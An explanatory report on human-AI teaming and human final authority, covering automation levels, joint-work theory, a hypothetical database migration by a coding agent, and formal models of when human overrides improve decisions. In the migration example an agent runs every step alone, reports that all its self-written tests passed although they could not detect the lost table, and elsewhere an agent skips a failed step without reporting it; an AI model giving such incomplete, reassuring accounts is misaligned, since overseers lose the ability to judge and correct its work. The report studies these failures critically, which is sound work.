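# Human-AI teaming and the limits of human final authority

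## What a human-AI team is and what final authority means

Human-AI teaming is work in which people and AI systems do different parts of one job and depend on each other to complete it. Researchers have studied it in aviation, healthcare, emergency response and, surprisingly often, video games. In many of these teams, a person has final authority, which means that they decide whether the AI system's proposals take effect.

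An everyday example is a developer working with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read files, edit them and run commands. Suppose the developer asks the agent to find out why a test keeps failing. The agent reads the code, changes two files and stops. The screen shows a command that would erase and rebuild a database, with one button to allow it and one to refuse. The developer looks at it for a few seconds and allows it.

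Whether the developer and the AI work well as a team is a separate question from whether that pause is a safeguard. Teamwork depends on what each supplies to the other over the whole job, and a pair can work together fluently with no approval step at all. How much the approval protects anyone depends on what the developer knew, how closely they read the command, and what a refusal would have prevented. It protects nobody if the developer has stopped reading, as may happen after clicking "allow" two hundred times in a week.

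### Roles, a goal and dependence

The usual definition of a team comes from the psychology of human groups: its members depend on one another, have their own roles and responsibilities, and come together to reach a particular goal. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review of the research written with military use in mind, adopts this definition and adds that a "teammate" need not be human, since people and animals make good teams. Two members are technically enough, though most research on teams concerns three or more.

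The roles in the database scene are clear: the agent searches and edits the code, while the developer chose the task and knows what the database is for. The shared goal is harder to define. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, ask what it could mean to share a goal with an AI at all. For this report, it is enough that the system's actions serve the outcome the person wants, whether or not the system wants anything.

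Interdependence matters most. It means that one party's action needs, or gains from, something the other does or knows. The agent needs the developer to tell it that a colleague keeps records in the database, since the code doesn't show this, and the developer needs to learn from the agent what problem the command is meant to solve before judging it. If neither shares this information, they are doing little more than working side by side.

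One fuller definition, which Hughes and Habli quote, also requires roles that adapt as the work proceeds, shared awareness of the situation, trust, and shared mental models (matching pictures of how the task and the partner work). These read better as conditions for a good team, since a flight crew whose members distrust each other is still a crew, though a poor one. Theories of joint work address what partners need to work well, chiefly the ability to observe, predict and direct one another.

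Other researchers think that whether a machine is a tool or a teammate depends partly on how its user sees it. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) compares an autopilot with an autonomous drone that flies as a pilot's wingman. The pilot's life depends on the machine in both cases, but the pilot sets the autopilot much as one picks a floor in a lift, and would probably recoil from the drone. This is a plausible thought experiment about how people experience machines. A definition based on roles, goal and dependence is more practical, because an observer can apply it without asking anyone how they feel.

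### What researchers have studied under the name

Hughes and Habli searched three databases for experiments that used the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords. They kept 54 studies and sorted them by four features: how the members depend on each other, whether they can swap roles, who leads, and how information flows.

Hughes and Habli call the largest group, with 18 studies, "AI Assistant". The system recommends something, such as a label for a photograph, and the person considers it and decides before moving on to the next photograph. Either party could do the task alone. Six other studies involve what they call forced dependency. In one of them, a person and an AI run a kitchen in the video game *Overcooked*, where each has access to only some of the steps, such as chopping or frying, so an order needs both. Eleven studies involve crews of three or more with different jobs,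 such as an AI navigator with a human pilot and a human photographer on a reconnaissance mission. In seven more, people and AI systems do the same job side by side, such as scoring goals together in a car-football game. The remaining twelve studies fit none of these types.

The proportions are rough, because one researcher did all the coding and the search missed work under related labels such as "human-autonomy teaming". But labelling photographs with a machine's advice and scoring goals alongside a machine share almost no team features, and Hughes and Habli reasonably doubt that findings from one will apply to the other. They also calculate that a strict definition, under which the AI must be more than a tool and must contribute something unique, would exclude 25 of the 54 studies. Under the looser test of dependence, an assistant whose advice improves the person's decision still belongs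 to a team, though a minimal one.

The coding agent falls between the types. The developer could probably fix the test alone, as with an assistant, but the work goes back and forth over many steps, and the agent cannot run the command without consent. Most experiments on human final authority use the assistant pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many experiments. In more than 95% of the systems it covered, a person made the final decision after input from the AI. Results from such one-shot advice may have little bearing on a long job in which the agent needs consent partway through.

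### Ten levels of automation

Final authority is a person's right to decide whether an AI output or action takes effect. The standard way to distinguish its forms is a ten-level scale that the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published the version now in common use. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman reprints it in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The levels, paraphrased, are as follows.

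| Level | What the computer does | What this leaves the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The whole task |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Advice |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Advice |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Advice |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person agrees | Approval |
| 6 | Allows a limited time to object, then acts | Time-limited veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Action reported afterwards |
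| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | A report for those who ask |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | Perhaps a report |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

The database command is at level 5. The same agent might read files at level 7 and ask only before it deletes something, so one system can operate at several levels, depending on the action.

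Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the person doesn't respond. At level 5 the AI needs approval, which is consent given before the action takes effect, so nothing happens while the developer is at lunch. At level 6 the AI goes ahead unless the person uses a veto, which is the power to stop or reverse the action, so it deletes the database if the developer is away. Up to level 6 the person can still override the system, meaning they can decide something other than what it proposed, before anything happens. At level 7 they learn of the action only after it is over and can at best repair the damage.

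Shneiderman calls the scale "mind-limiting" because it has a single dimension, on which more automation always means less human control. He argues that designers should seek high automation and high human control together. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the approach by splitting a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out), so that a designer can automate the first two heavily and leave the choice to a person. The National Academies committee sums up a harsher criticism, that such scales treat people and machines as interchangeable and fix the division of work in advance. The human-factors researchers David Kaber and Mica Endsley have replied that levels can shift during a task, and that "semi-autonomous" has no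 definite meaning without levels.

The reply holds if the scale is used only to record who acts, who is told about it, and when. The ten levels do not measure whether the person understands what they are approving, which is a separate dimension.

### Why people usually get the last word

Responsibility is the reason institutions most visibly care about. If an action causes harm, somebody has to answer for it, and an AI system cannot be sued or struck off a register. Hughes and Habli connect clear definitions of teams with the allocation of moral responsibility and legal liability, and with the risk of "responsibility gaps", harms for which nobody can properly answer. A human signature formally makes someone responsible, but whether that person can properly answer for the harm depends on whether they could have known better. It is doubtful that someone who had no means of judging the output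 should be blamed.

People also have final authority because a system may competently pursue the wrong goal. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that legal, ethical or safety reasons sometimes rule out full automation, and they mention cases in which an AI does not align with human values. This reason remains even when a system becomes more accurate, because being good at meeting a goal does not settle who should choose it.

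Another argument for human final authority is that humans may know things the machine does not. Lyons and colleagues write that automation cannot handle situations it was not programmed for, whereas autonomy, as they use the term, can learn and generalise. If so, the argument weakens as systems generalise better. It still applies because much of what matters is local. For example, the developer may know about the colleague's records from having had lunch with them.

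The argument keeps a person in place for unusual cases, but long experience with automation suggests that supervisors are least ready for those cases. The National Academies committee cites Endsley's "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to have the critical information and be able to take over when they must. The committee reports that intermediate levels of automation leave people better informed than full automation does, but generally not by enough to make up for what they lose by not doing the task themselves.

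Designers sometimes reverse the order of authority between human and machine. The US Air Force has fitted fighter aircraft with an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes over the controls when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. There is no time to ask for the pilot's approval, and a pilot who has blacked out could not give it. The committee notes that the system is credited with saving several lives but may also make pilots complacent. The case for human final authority is therefore strong in general, but it still has to be made for each kind of decision, partly on the basis of how much time is available.

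The committee treats the control structure as a separate matter from whether the parties form a team. It gives the example of an aircraft crew, in which one member navigates and the pilot is in command and makes the final decisions, but both belong to the team. The typology of Hughes and Habli likewise includes teams with a designated leader and teams that share the lead.

### Competent, legible, safe

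A team with a person in charge can do well on one measure and badly on another, so judging it requires more than one measure.

A human-AI team is competent if its result is at least as good as the better party would have reached alone. Augmentation means that the person with AI does better than the person alone, which can still fall short of this standard. Synergy, which many papers call complementarity, exceeds it, because the person with AI does better than either the person or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants did two tasks through the same interface, each with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which is augmentation but still below the AI's own score. In classifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which is synergy.

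The hotel review result is closer to the average. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers experiments with generative AI. On average, the combination beat the person alone by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.53) and fell short of the better party alone by about a third of a standard deviation (g = -0.35). The exact values deserve some caution because AI agents did the searching and extraction with only small human audits, but the 2024 meta-analysis shows the same pattern. The two figures also rest on different sets of data. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes include a measurement of the AI alone, so the rest can show augmentation but not whether the team was competent.

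The yardstick covers only what the experimenters measured, typically accuracy or quality, so it leaves out responsibility and values. It also doesn't apply to tasks that one party cannot do at all without the other, and Vaccaro and colleagues excluded such tasks in 2024. For the *Overcooked* kitchen, the sensible comparison is with another way of dividing the same work.

Legibility is how far a person can tell, early enough to act, what an AI system is doing and what will follow. The person needs to know both. The developer could read every character of the database command and still not foresee whose records it would destroy. Putting more information on the screen is not enough either, because transparency helps only once the person is paying attention to the system, as the National Academies committee observes. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues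 (2026) conclude from 104 empirical studies that teaming works best when, among other things, users can form accurate expectations of the AI and get cues that help them judge when to rely on it without adding to their load. They did not grade the quality of those studies, so their conclusion is closer to an informed summary of the field than to a measured effect.

An arrangement is safe if it prevents harm or allows people to undo it, so safety depends on the whole set-up, including the human approval. Suppose a person carelessly approves a command that deletes a database. If there is a backup from an hour ago, only an hour's work is lost. Without a backup, the few seconds the person spends reading the command before approving it are the only protection against losing all the data.

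All three are hardest to secure in novel conditions, meaning situations unlike those in which the AI's makers trained or tested it, or unlike those in which the person learned to work with it. The database could be novel in both senses. The agent's makers may have tested it only on disposable databases, and the developer may have spent a month approving harmless commands.

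## Theories of joint work: observing, predicting and directing a partner

A developer who has approved an agent's harmless commands for a month may still not know what the agent would do halfway through a dangerous one, or how to stop it at that point. Theories of joint work are attempts to explain what partners need from each other to avoid such surprises.

One widely cited account grew out of the study of conversation. In the 1990s Herbert Clark described how much coordination two people need just to talk: they take turns, check that the other has followed, and repair misunderstandings. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, applied these ideas to teamwork in general and asked what a machine would have to do to take part. Their four requirements are that the partners agree to work together, maintain common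 ground, can predict each other, and can redirect each other.

### How each requirement fails

The agreement usually goes unspoken. Each party accepts some inconvenience for the sake of the joint task and agrees to tell the others before dropping out. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, borrow the example of Bob, who doesn't know the way home from a party and plans to follow Alice's car. Suppose a friend arranges this and Bob never hears Alice agree. When she turns down several side streets, he may decide she is lost and drive off, leaving her to circle back and look for him. Both can drive well, but neither knows whether the other is still in the convoy. Like Bob, a coding agent that skips a failed step without reporting it leaves its partner unaware that it has stopped following the plan.

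Common ground is the knowledge and assumptions that the parties share and know they share. It lets them be brief. For example, a relay runner shouts one word, and the next runner puts a hand back for the baton. Common ground often fails when one party wrongly assumes that the other knows something. The other has no idea that there is anything to ask about, so the first party takes the silence as confirmation.

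Klein and colleagues describe a flight from Dallas to Miami. The airline's dispatcher rerouted it around a line of thunderstorms, and the captain agreed. A second air traffic control centre, which lacked complete weather information, then put the aircraft back on its original route. The captain accepted this, assuming the centre knew about the storms. The dispatcher, who had about 30 other aircraft to look after, thought the matter was settled. The aircraft circled south of the storms until it began to run low on fuel, and the crew then flew through the weather to land.

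The same chapter describes a flight simulation in which pilots failed to predict what the flight computer would do. The pilots entered altitude limits for their approach to one runway, and a controller then switched them to another. When they entered the new runway, the computer deleted the limits, which a human co-pilot would have known to keep. The only sign was that two indications vanished from the display. Four of the 18 experienced pilots never noticed or understood what had happened, and 12 of the other 14 could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits.

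Those 12 pilots also show why the ability to redirect a partner is a separate requirement. They knew that something was wrong and had the authority to override the computer, but they ran out of time. *Ten Challenges* describes a slower version of the same problem, in which automation compensates for ice on a wing without telling the crew. When the automation nears its limit, the crew takes over an aircraft that is already hard to handle. An alarm at a fixed threshold often fails to solve this, because such alarms tend to go off too early or too late.

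The four requirements can also conflict. An agent that adapts to its user's habits becomes harder to predict, and signalling and checking take time that the partners could spend on the task.

### Coactive Design

In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) had already offered designers some of these ideas as advice. They argued that users must be able to see what automation is doing, see what it will do next, and redirect it fluently. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) turned the theory into a method for engineers who build robots.

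Johnson and colleagues divide interdependence into two kinds. A dependence is hard if the job cannot go ahead without help, as when a robot cannot lift a heavy object alone, and soft if help would only make the work faster or more reliable. Telling a colleague that you are running late, or that it has started to rain, is soft support. They suspect that soft support often separates great teams from good ones, but they did not measure this.

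To manage either kind, the partners need three things:

- Observability: each can see the relevant parts of the other's status and of what the other knows about the task and surroundings.
- Predictability: each acts regularly enough for the other to plan around it.
- Directability: each can influence what the other does, by a command, a suggestion or a well-timed warning.

Both partners need to observe, predict and direct each other, so the machine also has to pick up the person's signals, anticipate what the person will do, and be able to prompt them. For the person, observability and predictability together make the machine legible. The aim is to have enough of each for the job, since too much information can be as harmful as too little.

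Support can also create new needs. When a blind person relies on a guide dog to get around safely, the dog needs the person to choose where they go. Similarly, once an agent needs a person's consent, the person needs enough information to decide well whether to give it.

### A database migration, step by step

Suppose the developer and the coding agent have to migrate the database, which means rearranging its tables to suit a new version of the software. They close the service to customers for one night, and the agent rearranges the tables in place. The colleague who keeps records in the database has a separate table for them and uses a script to add to it around midnight.

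The table below applies the method of Johnson and colleagues to an invented case. The designer lists the steps, asks who can perform each one and who could support it, and uses the answers to work out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct. "Required" marks a hard dependence and "optional" a soft one.

| Step | Who can do it | Who can support it | What each must see | What each must foresee | What each must be able to change |
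|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The agent can draft the plan, but knows only what the code and the database show | Developer, required: knows who else uses the database | Developer: every table the agent intends to alter or delete, including those it thinks nobody uses. Agent: the developer's list of users | Developer: which records each step would destroy. Agent: when the developer can answer questions | Developer: the scope and order of the steps. Agent: the developer's assumptions, by raising a conflict before work starts |
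| Backup | The agent can copy the database and restore the copy on a spare machine | Developer, required: grants access to storage. Optional: looks for the colleague's records in the restored copy | Developer: the result of the test restore. Agent: whether it has access, and whether the developer found anything missing | Developer: how long a full restore would take. Agent: that the colleague's script will add records at midnight | Developer: the start time, if the restore fails. Agent: the developer's schedule, by refusing to go on without a good copy |
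| Change | The agent can do it quickly; the developer could do it slowly by hand | Developer, optional: watches for trouble and asks the colleague to hold the midnight script | Developer: the current step, and how many records it has altered against how many it should. Agent: any pause order, and any edits from outside | Developer: the next step, and the last point at which they can undo it. Agent: whether the developer plans to edit anything by hand | Developer: any step, by pausing, editing, skipping or reversing it. Agent: the developer's attention, by stopping and calling for help |
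| Check | The agent can count records and run tests, but cannot tell whether the records still make sense | Developer, required: compares old and new records, and asks the colleague to do the same | Developer: what the tests did not cover, as well as what passed. Agent: faults that people report | Developer: when the agent will delete the backup. Agent: which results the developer would count as failure | Developer: the outcome, by rejecting it and restoring the backup. Agent: the deadline, by asking for more time when results conflict |

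The full method would repeat the exercise with the roles reversed. For instance, the developer might take the backup by hand and the agent might test it.

Now suppose the agent goes through all four steps alone and asks for a single approval at six in the morning. It reports that every test has passed and asks whether to reopen the service. The developer has final authority but little information on which to base a decision. The agent wrote the tests from the same plan that left out the colleague's table, so they would pass whether or not that table survived. The developer never mentioned the colleague because nothing had prompted them to, and the agent had no reason to ask.

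The chance to pause before the deletion passed hours ago, and refusing now does not restore anything by itself. It helps only if the backup works and includes the records that the script added at midnight, and nobody has checked. A refusal also gives the agent very little information, because it does not explain what was wrong.

Four approval requests would be no better than one if each showed the same reassuring message. According to the table, the developer needs information and ways to intervene. Some steps may need no approval at all. If the developer has named the important database tables, held back the midnight script and tested a restored copy, they could reasonably let the change run while they sleep.

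Johnson and colleagues met a similar problem in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose. The team recorded a successful grasp and had the robot replay it. The robot could not tell whether it was holding the hose, and the replay gave the operator no chance to check, so the grasp kept failing. The team then let the operator watch the replay one step at a time, but a bad step still meant abandoning the sequence and recording it again. The version that worked also let the operator alter, repeat or skip steps. Over five runs of the hose task, the team used 50 of these scripts. Half ran without intervention and eight failed, but the team recovered from all eight.

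The operator gave 99% of the arm commands through one convenient display and the other 1% through a clumsier control that moved each joint separately. Three of the five runs would have failed without the clumsier control, but a designer looking only at how often people used each control might well have removed it.

The team came first of 26, scoring 52 of a possible 60 points, while the runner-up scored 39. This is encouraging, but the competition compared whole teams rather than design methods, and the winners had also put a great deal of work into making the robot walk reliably.

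### Sharing a picture without sharing all the knowledge

A related line of research studies shared mental models, which cover both the task (its goals, procedures and constraints) and the team (who does what and who is good at what). *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026), a review for Microsoft Research, reports that studies of human teams have repeatedly linked shared understanding to better coordination and performance.

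The partners' models have to fit together, but they don't have to be identical. The developer needs to know that the agent can handle table locks during a database change and that it knows nothing about the colleague, but doesn't need to know how the locks work. If everyone had to know everything, there would be little point in having different roles. Klein and colleagues add that differences in viewpoint can improve the work, because the partners have to reconcile them.

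Problems start when a difference in understanding goes unnoticed. In one of their examples, a speaker asked an assistant to send a colleague the presentation he had given in Scotland, so that the colleague could repeat it in Vienna. She sent only the slides, but he had also meant a separate file of exercises. None of the three had checked what "presentation" covered, and nobody caught the mistake until the day before the trip, when the speaker dropped in on the colleague and found him struggling to put together new material.

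For an AI system, "understanding" needs a more modest definition. Lindley and colleagues use the word for the representations an agent maintains and the actions it produces, without implying anything like human comprehension. They add that efforts to build shared understanding are often one-sided, because explanations help the person model the AI while the AI keeps no model of the person. They cite a 2024 study in which language models took fewer of the small steps, such as clarifying and acknowledging, that people use to establish that they understand each other. Newer models may do better, but an agent's fluent writing can easily give the impression that this checking has already happened.

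### When the files stay the same and the work moves on

The migration takes one night, but many projects with AI agents now run for months, with goals, plans and decisions stored in files that both people and agents consult. Lindley and colleagues argue that a file's meaning for the work can change even when nobody edits the file. They use the term "coordination continuity" for the extent to which partners keep a workable basis for acting together as the work progresses.

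They draw on three settings. The first was a small scientific team that kept a shared store of notes, definitions and specifications for its agents. The team also had an agent ask members structured questions, one at a time, before any analysis began. Once, three members gave three different answers to the same question, which exposed a disagreement that the files had not shown. But much of the discussion that settled such points was never recorded in the files, so people who later took over the work often learned what an agent had produced but not why.

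In the second setting, a machine-learning research team, members thought they were pursuing the same objective but had slightly different ideas about its priorities or what would count as success. They often discovered this only at the next meeting. Agents made the problem worse by increasing the volume of code and analysis beyond what any one person could follow.

The third setting was the researchers' shared workspace. Their agents consulted the written goals first, but the team's intentions kept changing in meetings and in conversations with agents. The workspace held 186 meeting transcripts by the time of writing, and it was hard to tell which of this material an agent was using.

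The researchers describe a cycle in which partners build a basis for action, act on it, drift apart and rebuild it. Rebuilding matters most at "consequential moments", when someone is about to rely on a plan or goal that may be out of date and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. One such moment in the migration comes just before the agent deletes a table. If the developer approved the plan on Monday and the colleague started using that table on Wednesday, the approval is still genuine on Thursday night, but the plan is out of date.

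This adds time to the requirements of Coactive Design, because what a partner could see and predict last week may no longer hold. But the evidence is thin. The two outside teams had four and seven participants, AI tools helped analyse the material, and the third case is the researchers' account of themselves. Lindley and colleagues say that the cases illustrate the framework but do not confirm it, and that it "has not yet been prospectively tested".

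### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Some researchers reject the comparison with human teams. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass wrote that "robots fail as teammates", and *Hitting the Books*, an essay against humanlike robots, quotes them with approval. They objected that the word "teammate" implies a robot can fill a human role and encourages people to treat it accordingly. *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a post on a forum for human-factors researchers, gives the usual reasons for doubt, which are that machines lack robust mental models and have limited self-awareness. William Clancey, whose view Klein and colleagues discuss, preferred to call software agents assistants. He held that real collaboration requires a kind of consciousness that lets a participant have its own projects.

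Shneiderman's objection is more practical. According to SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers*, he agrees that the metaphor leads designers to imitate human abilities when they could use what computers do distinctively well, such as searching huge databases. The article also quotes information scientist Lionel Robert, who warns that people who treat robots as teammates may come to expect them to bear responsibility.

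The point about responsibility is the most serious. Saying "the team lost the records" can help the company that built the agent, and the manager who gave it access to the database, avoid blame. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees about the qualities they wanted in human co-workers or in AI, and found disagreement over whether an AI should own outcomes. The researchers themselves hold that a person and an AI may do similar work without having the same obligations.

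People who defend describing human-machine work as teamwork often point to search-and-rescue dogs. Klein and colleagues defend the term more modestly. They accept that people and machines do not work together the way people work with each other, but they keep the term because it may help designers prevent surprises.

That defence works for most of the theory. The pilots in the simulation needed to know that the computer had deleted their altitude limits, whether one calls it a teammate, a tool or an appliance. Observability, predictability and directability can be written as specifications for a machine. The agreement to work together is harder to specify because it involves a commitment, and nobody can hold software to a promise. A designer can require an agent to report when it fails or stops, which preserves the useful part of the agreement. If a report is missing, the people who built,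 deployed or supervised the agent are responsible, and calling it a teammate should not change that.

### What theory can settle

These theories help people decide where to look for problems. A designer who fills in the migration table will probably find the untested backup, and an investigator who asks what each party assumed the others knew would soon have found the gap over Miami. They can also show that an arrangement is inadequate in principle. If the only control is a button that appears after the deletion, the developer cannot prevent it, however careful they are.

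We cannot tell from these theories how often such failures happen or how much any remedy would help. Their cases are mostly chosen to illustrate the point, and in hindsight almost any failure of coordination looks like a loss of common ground. The theories also don't explain how to trade one requirement against another. A developer who gets a detailed report on every step of the migration might catch the missing table, or might stop reading by the third report.

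Only a comparison could settle that. Researchers could give some developers the views and controls in the table and others only the single approval at six in the morning, hide a colleague's records in every database, and count how many of those records survive. Experiments with mixed drone crews have tested one part of this, the exchange of information between teammates.

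## Formal models of when a human's last word improves a decision

A developer who can clearly see every step and pause the system can still make the wrong decision. Formal models help work out how good a person's decisions have to be for their last word to improve the outcome. They treat the job as a series of cases with right and wrong answers, which leaves out a great deal but allows the conditions for success to be stated exactly.

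### The override rule

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, give the usual condition for synergy, which in slightly simpler notation is:

L(pair) < min{L(person), L(AI)}

Loss (L) is a measure of error. A human-AI pair achieves synergy when its loss is lower than that of either the person or the AI alone. For example, if loss is the number of wrong answers in 100 cases, and the person alone makes 25 errors while the AI alone makes 20, the pair achieves synergy with 19 or fewer.

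Now suppose the person sees each of the AI's answers and either approves or overrides it, and each case has one right answer. Approving an answer changes nothing. Overriding a right answer always introduces an error. Overriding a wrong answer corrects the error if the person's own answer is right, and otherwise swaps one error for another. So:

L(pair) = L(AI) − errors corrected + errors introduced

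Overrides help only if they correct more errors than they introduce. Synergy also requires the pair to outperform the person working alone, which takes a separate measurement.

In this example, Ruth and Omar each have the last word over an AI that is right in 80 of 100 cases. The last column shows Omar's results after conditions change and the AI becomes less accurate, while his overrides stay the same.

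| | Ruth | Omar | Omar, new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the AI alone gets right | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Overrides | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Right answers overridden (errors introduced) | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong answers overridden | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Errors corrected | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cases the pair gets right | 74 | 83 | 63 |
| AI errors approved | 12 | 13 | 33 |

Ruth spots more of the AI's errors than Omar does, but they correct the same number. She also rejects 12 good answers, which makes the results worse. Someone who compared the two only by the errors they caught would wrongly choose Ruth.

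When conditions change, Omar's overrides still improve on the AI by three cases, so by the rule his last word is still worth having. But he now approves 33 of the AI's 40 errors. To get back to 83 right answers, he would have to correct 23 of those 40 without making any mistaken overrides. If he could have got 70 right by himself, he would do better without the AI. His manager might not notice the problem from the logs, since Omar still overrides one case in ten.

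The rule as stated gives every error the same weight, but errors are seldom equally harmful. If one refusal saves a colleague's records and a dozen needless refusals waste a few minutes each, the developer has done well despite a poor score. The same rule works with harm in place of the number of errors, so overrides help if they prevent more harm than they cause.

### Why trusting the more confident party can fail

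Omar can only count his good and bad overrides afterwards. When he makes the decision, he has his own opinion, the AI's opinion and some idea of how confident each of them is. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that almost any fixed rule for combining two opinions, including following the more confident party, can make the pair perform worse than either party alone.

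Their theorem makes the generous assumption that both parties are calibrated, so that, for example, of all the cases to which a party gives a 60% chance, 60% turn out to be positive. Each party can then answer yes-or-no questions alone by saying yes when its probability is above 50%. A collaboration strategy is a fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into one answer. Peng and Garg's team call a strategy reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate party, which is a very low bar. They prove that every reliable strategy essentially always follows the same party, except when the other party is completely certain.

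This invented example copies the construction in their proof. A doctor and an AI each estimate the chance that a patient is ill. There are 24 patients in six groups.

| Group | Patients | Actually ill | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | All | 60% | 30% |
| B | 2 | None | 60% | 0% |
| C | 7 | None | 0% | 30% |
| D | 3 | All | 30% | 60% |
| E | 2 | None | 0% | 60% |
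| F | 7 | None | 30% | 0% |

The doctor and the AI are both perfectly calibrated. The doctor gives 60% to five patients, of whom three are ill, and 30% to ten patients, of whom three are ill. None of the patients given 0% is ill. The AI's figures work out the same way. Alone, each diagnoses 19 of the 24 patients correctly.

If they follow whichever estimate is further from 50%, or average the two, they call every patient healthy. They get 18 right and miss all six people who are ill.

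Calibration holds over all the patients who get a certain figure, but not necessarily over those about whom the other party disagrees. The AI's 30% is accurate across the ten patients who get it, but the ones among them to whom the doctor gives 60% are all ill.

The exception for certainty allows some teamwork. If the doctor decides every case except those in which the AI gives 0%, the two together get 21 right, which is synergy. Peng and colleagues suggest this as a practical division of labour, in which one party decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. But the guarantee doesn't hold if the party stepping in is only 95% sure. A calibrated party is never wrong when it claims certainty, and few people or AI systems meet that standard even in familiar conditions.

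Two kinds of extra knowledge can also overcome the theorem's limit. One is knowing that the parties' errors are independent, in which case combining their answers can improve accuracy, as in Condorcet's eighteenth-century result about majority votes on juries. Independence is hard to guarantee when a doctor and an AI study the same scan. The other is knowing how the two parties' estimates, taken together, relate to the diagnosis. Someone who kept a record of both estimates and the eventual diagnosis would notice that 60% from one party and 30% from the other always meant illness. Knowing this, the pair would get all 24 patients right.

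A log of approvals shows what the person allowed, but not what they would have answered alone. Records also go out of date when conditions change.

The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, so a strategy that fails in one carefully built example may still do well in most hospitals. It also applies only to yes-or-no answers scored as right or wrong. If the score is instead the squared error of the probabilities, averaging the human's and the AI's probabilities never does worse than the less accurate of the two. Experiments are needed to measure how often people and AI achieve synergy in practice.

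### Pooling knowledge by taking turns

The doctor and the AI in the example each gave one number, but they might have done better by responding to each other. This idea starts from a theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) about two people who have the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either sees any evidence, and then update on different evidence. If their new probabilities for some event are common knowledge (each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on), the numbers must be equal.

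The intuition is that disagreement is evidence. If someone who reasons as well as the doctor reaches a different figure, they must have seen something the doctor hasn't. The theorem describes where such people end up, and later researchers worked out how they could get there by taking turns announcing their estimates.

Suppose an AI model sees a patient's blood test, which shows pattern A or pattern B, and a doctor examines the patient for tenderness. Both know how 40 earlier patients turned out:

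| | Tender | Not tender |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 9 of 10 ill | 1 of 10 ill |
| Pattern B | 3 of 10 ill | 7 of 10 ill |

A new patient has pattern A and is tender. Neither party reveals its evidence, and they exchange only probabilities.

1. The model starts. Of the 20 earlier patients with pattern A, ten were ill, so it gives 50%.
2. The doctor learns nothing from this, since pattern B would also have given 50%. But the patient is tender, and 12 of the 20 tender patients were ill, so the doctor answers 60%.
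3. Without tenderness the doctor would have answered 40%. The model can therefore infer that the patient is tender, and with pattern A that means 90%.
4. With pattern B the model would now have given 30%. The doctor can therefore infer pattern A, and also answers 90%.

The doctor and the model have reached the same figure they would have reached by sharing all their evidence. If the doctor could only have accepted or rejected the model's initial estimate of 50%, their useful information would not have been combined.

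Real doctors don't share a table of probabilities with their software or update perfectly. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces these assumptions with a weaker one called conversation calibration. The model meets this condition if, among all the cases in which the doctor had just answered 60% and the model then gave 90%, about 90% of the patients were ill, and likewise for every other pair of numbers. The doctor has to meet the same condition in reply, and neither has to take the earlier conversation into account.

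Under that condition, and given enough cases, the two parties agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds in all but a fraction δ of cases, where ε is the largest gap that still counts as agreement. When they agree, their final estimates are also more accurate than either party's first estimates. With a gap of ten percentage points and a guarantee for 90% of cases, the upper limit is 1,000 rounds. The example above needed only four, but a guarantee that allows up to 1,000 would be of little use on a busy ward.

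A second version lets the doctor name a treatment or a test instead of a probability, which doctors are probably more used to doing. The parties stop when each considers the other's choice nearly as good as its own. The limit then falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds for the same values.

Collina and colleagues provide an algorithm that makes any predictive model meet the condition, but nothing ensures that the doctor meets it. The guarantee also does not cover some cases, in which someone still has to make the final decision.

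Agreement can also come too early. Suppose that among the earlier patients with pattern B, 10% of those with tenderness were ill, and 90% of those without it were. Now each party's evidence is useless by itself. The model and the doctor both give 50% and agree at once, even though their combined evidence would put the new patient's risk at 90%.

Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, use a similar example with two coin flips and give a condition that rules such cases out. Roughly, whenever the combined evidence can beat a constant guess, at least one party's own evidence must also beat it, if only slightly. Under this condition, their protocol does at least as well as the best predictor in a chosen class that can use everyone's evidence at once. In the original table, the doctor's examination was slightly informative, which was enough to start the exchange.

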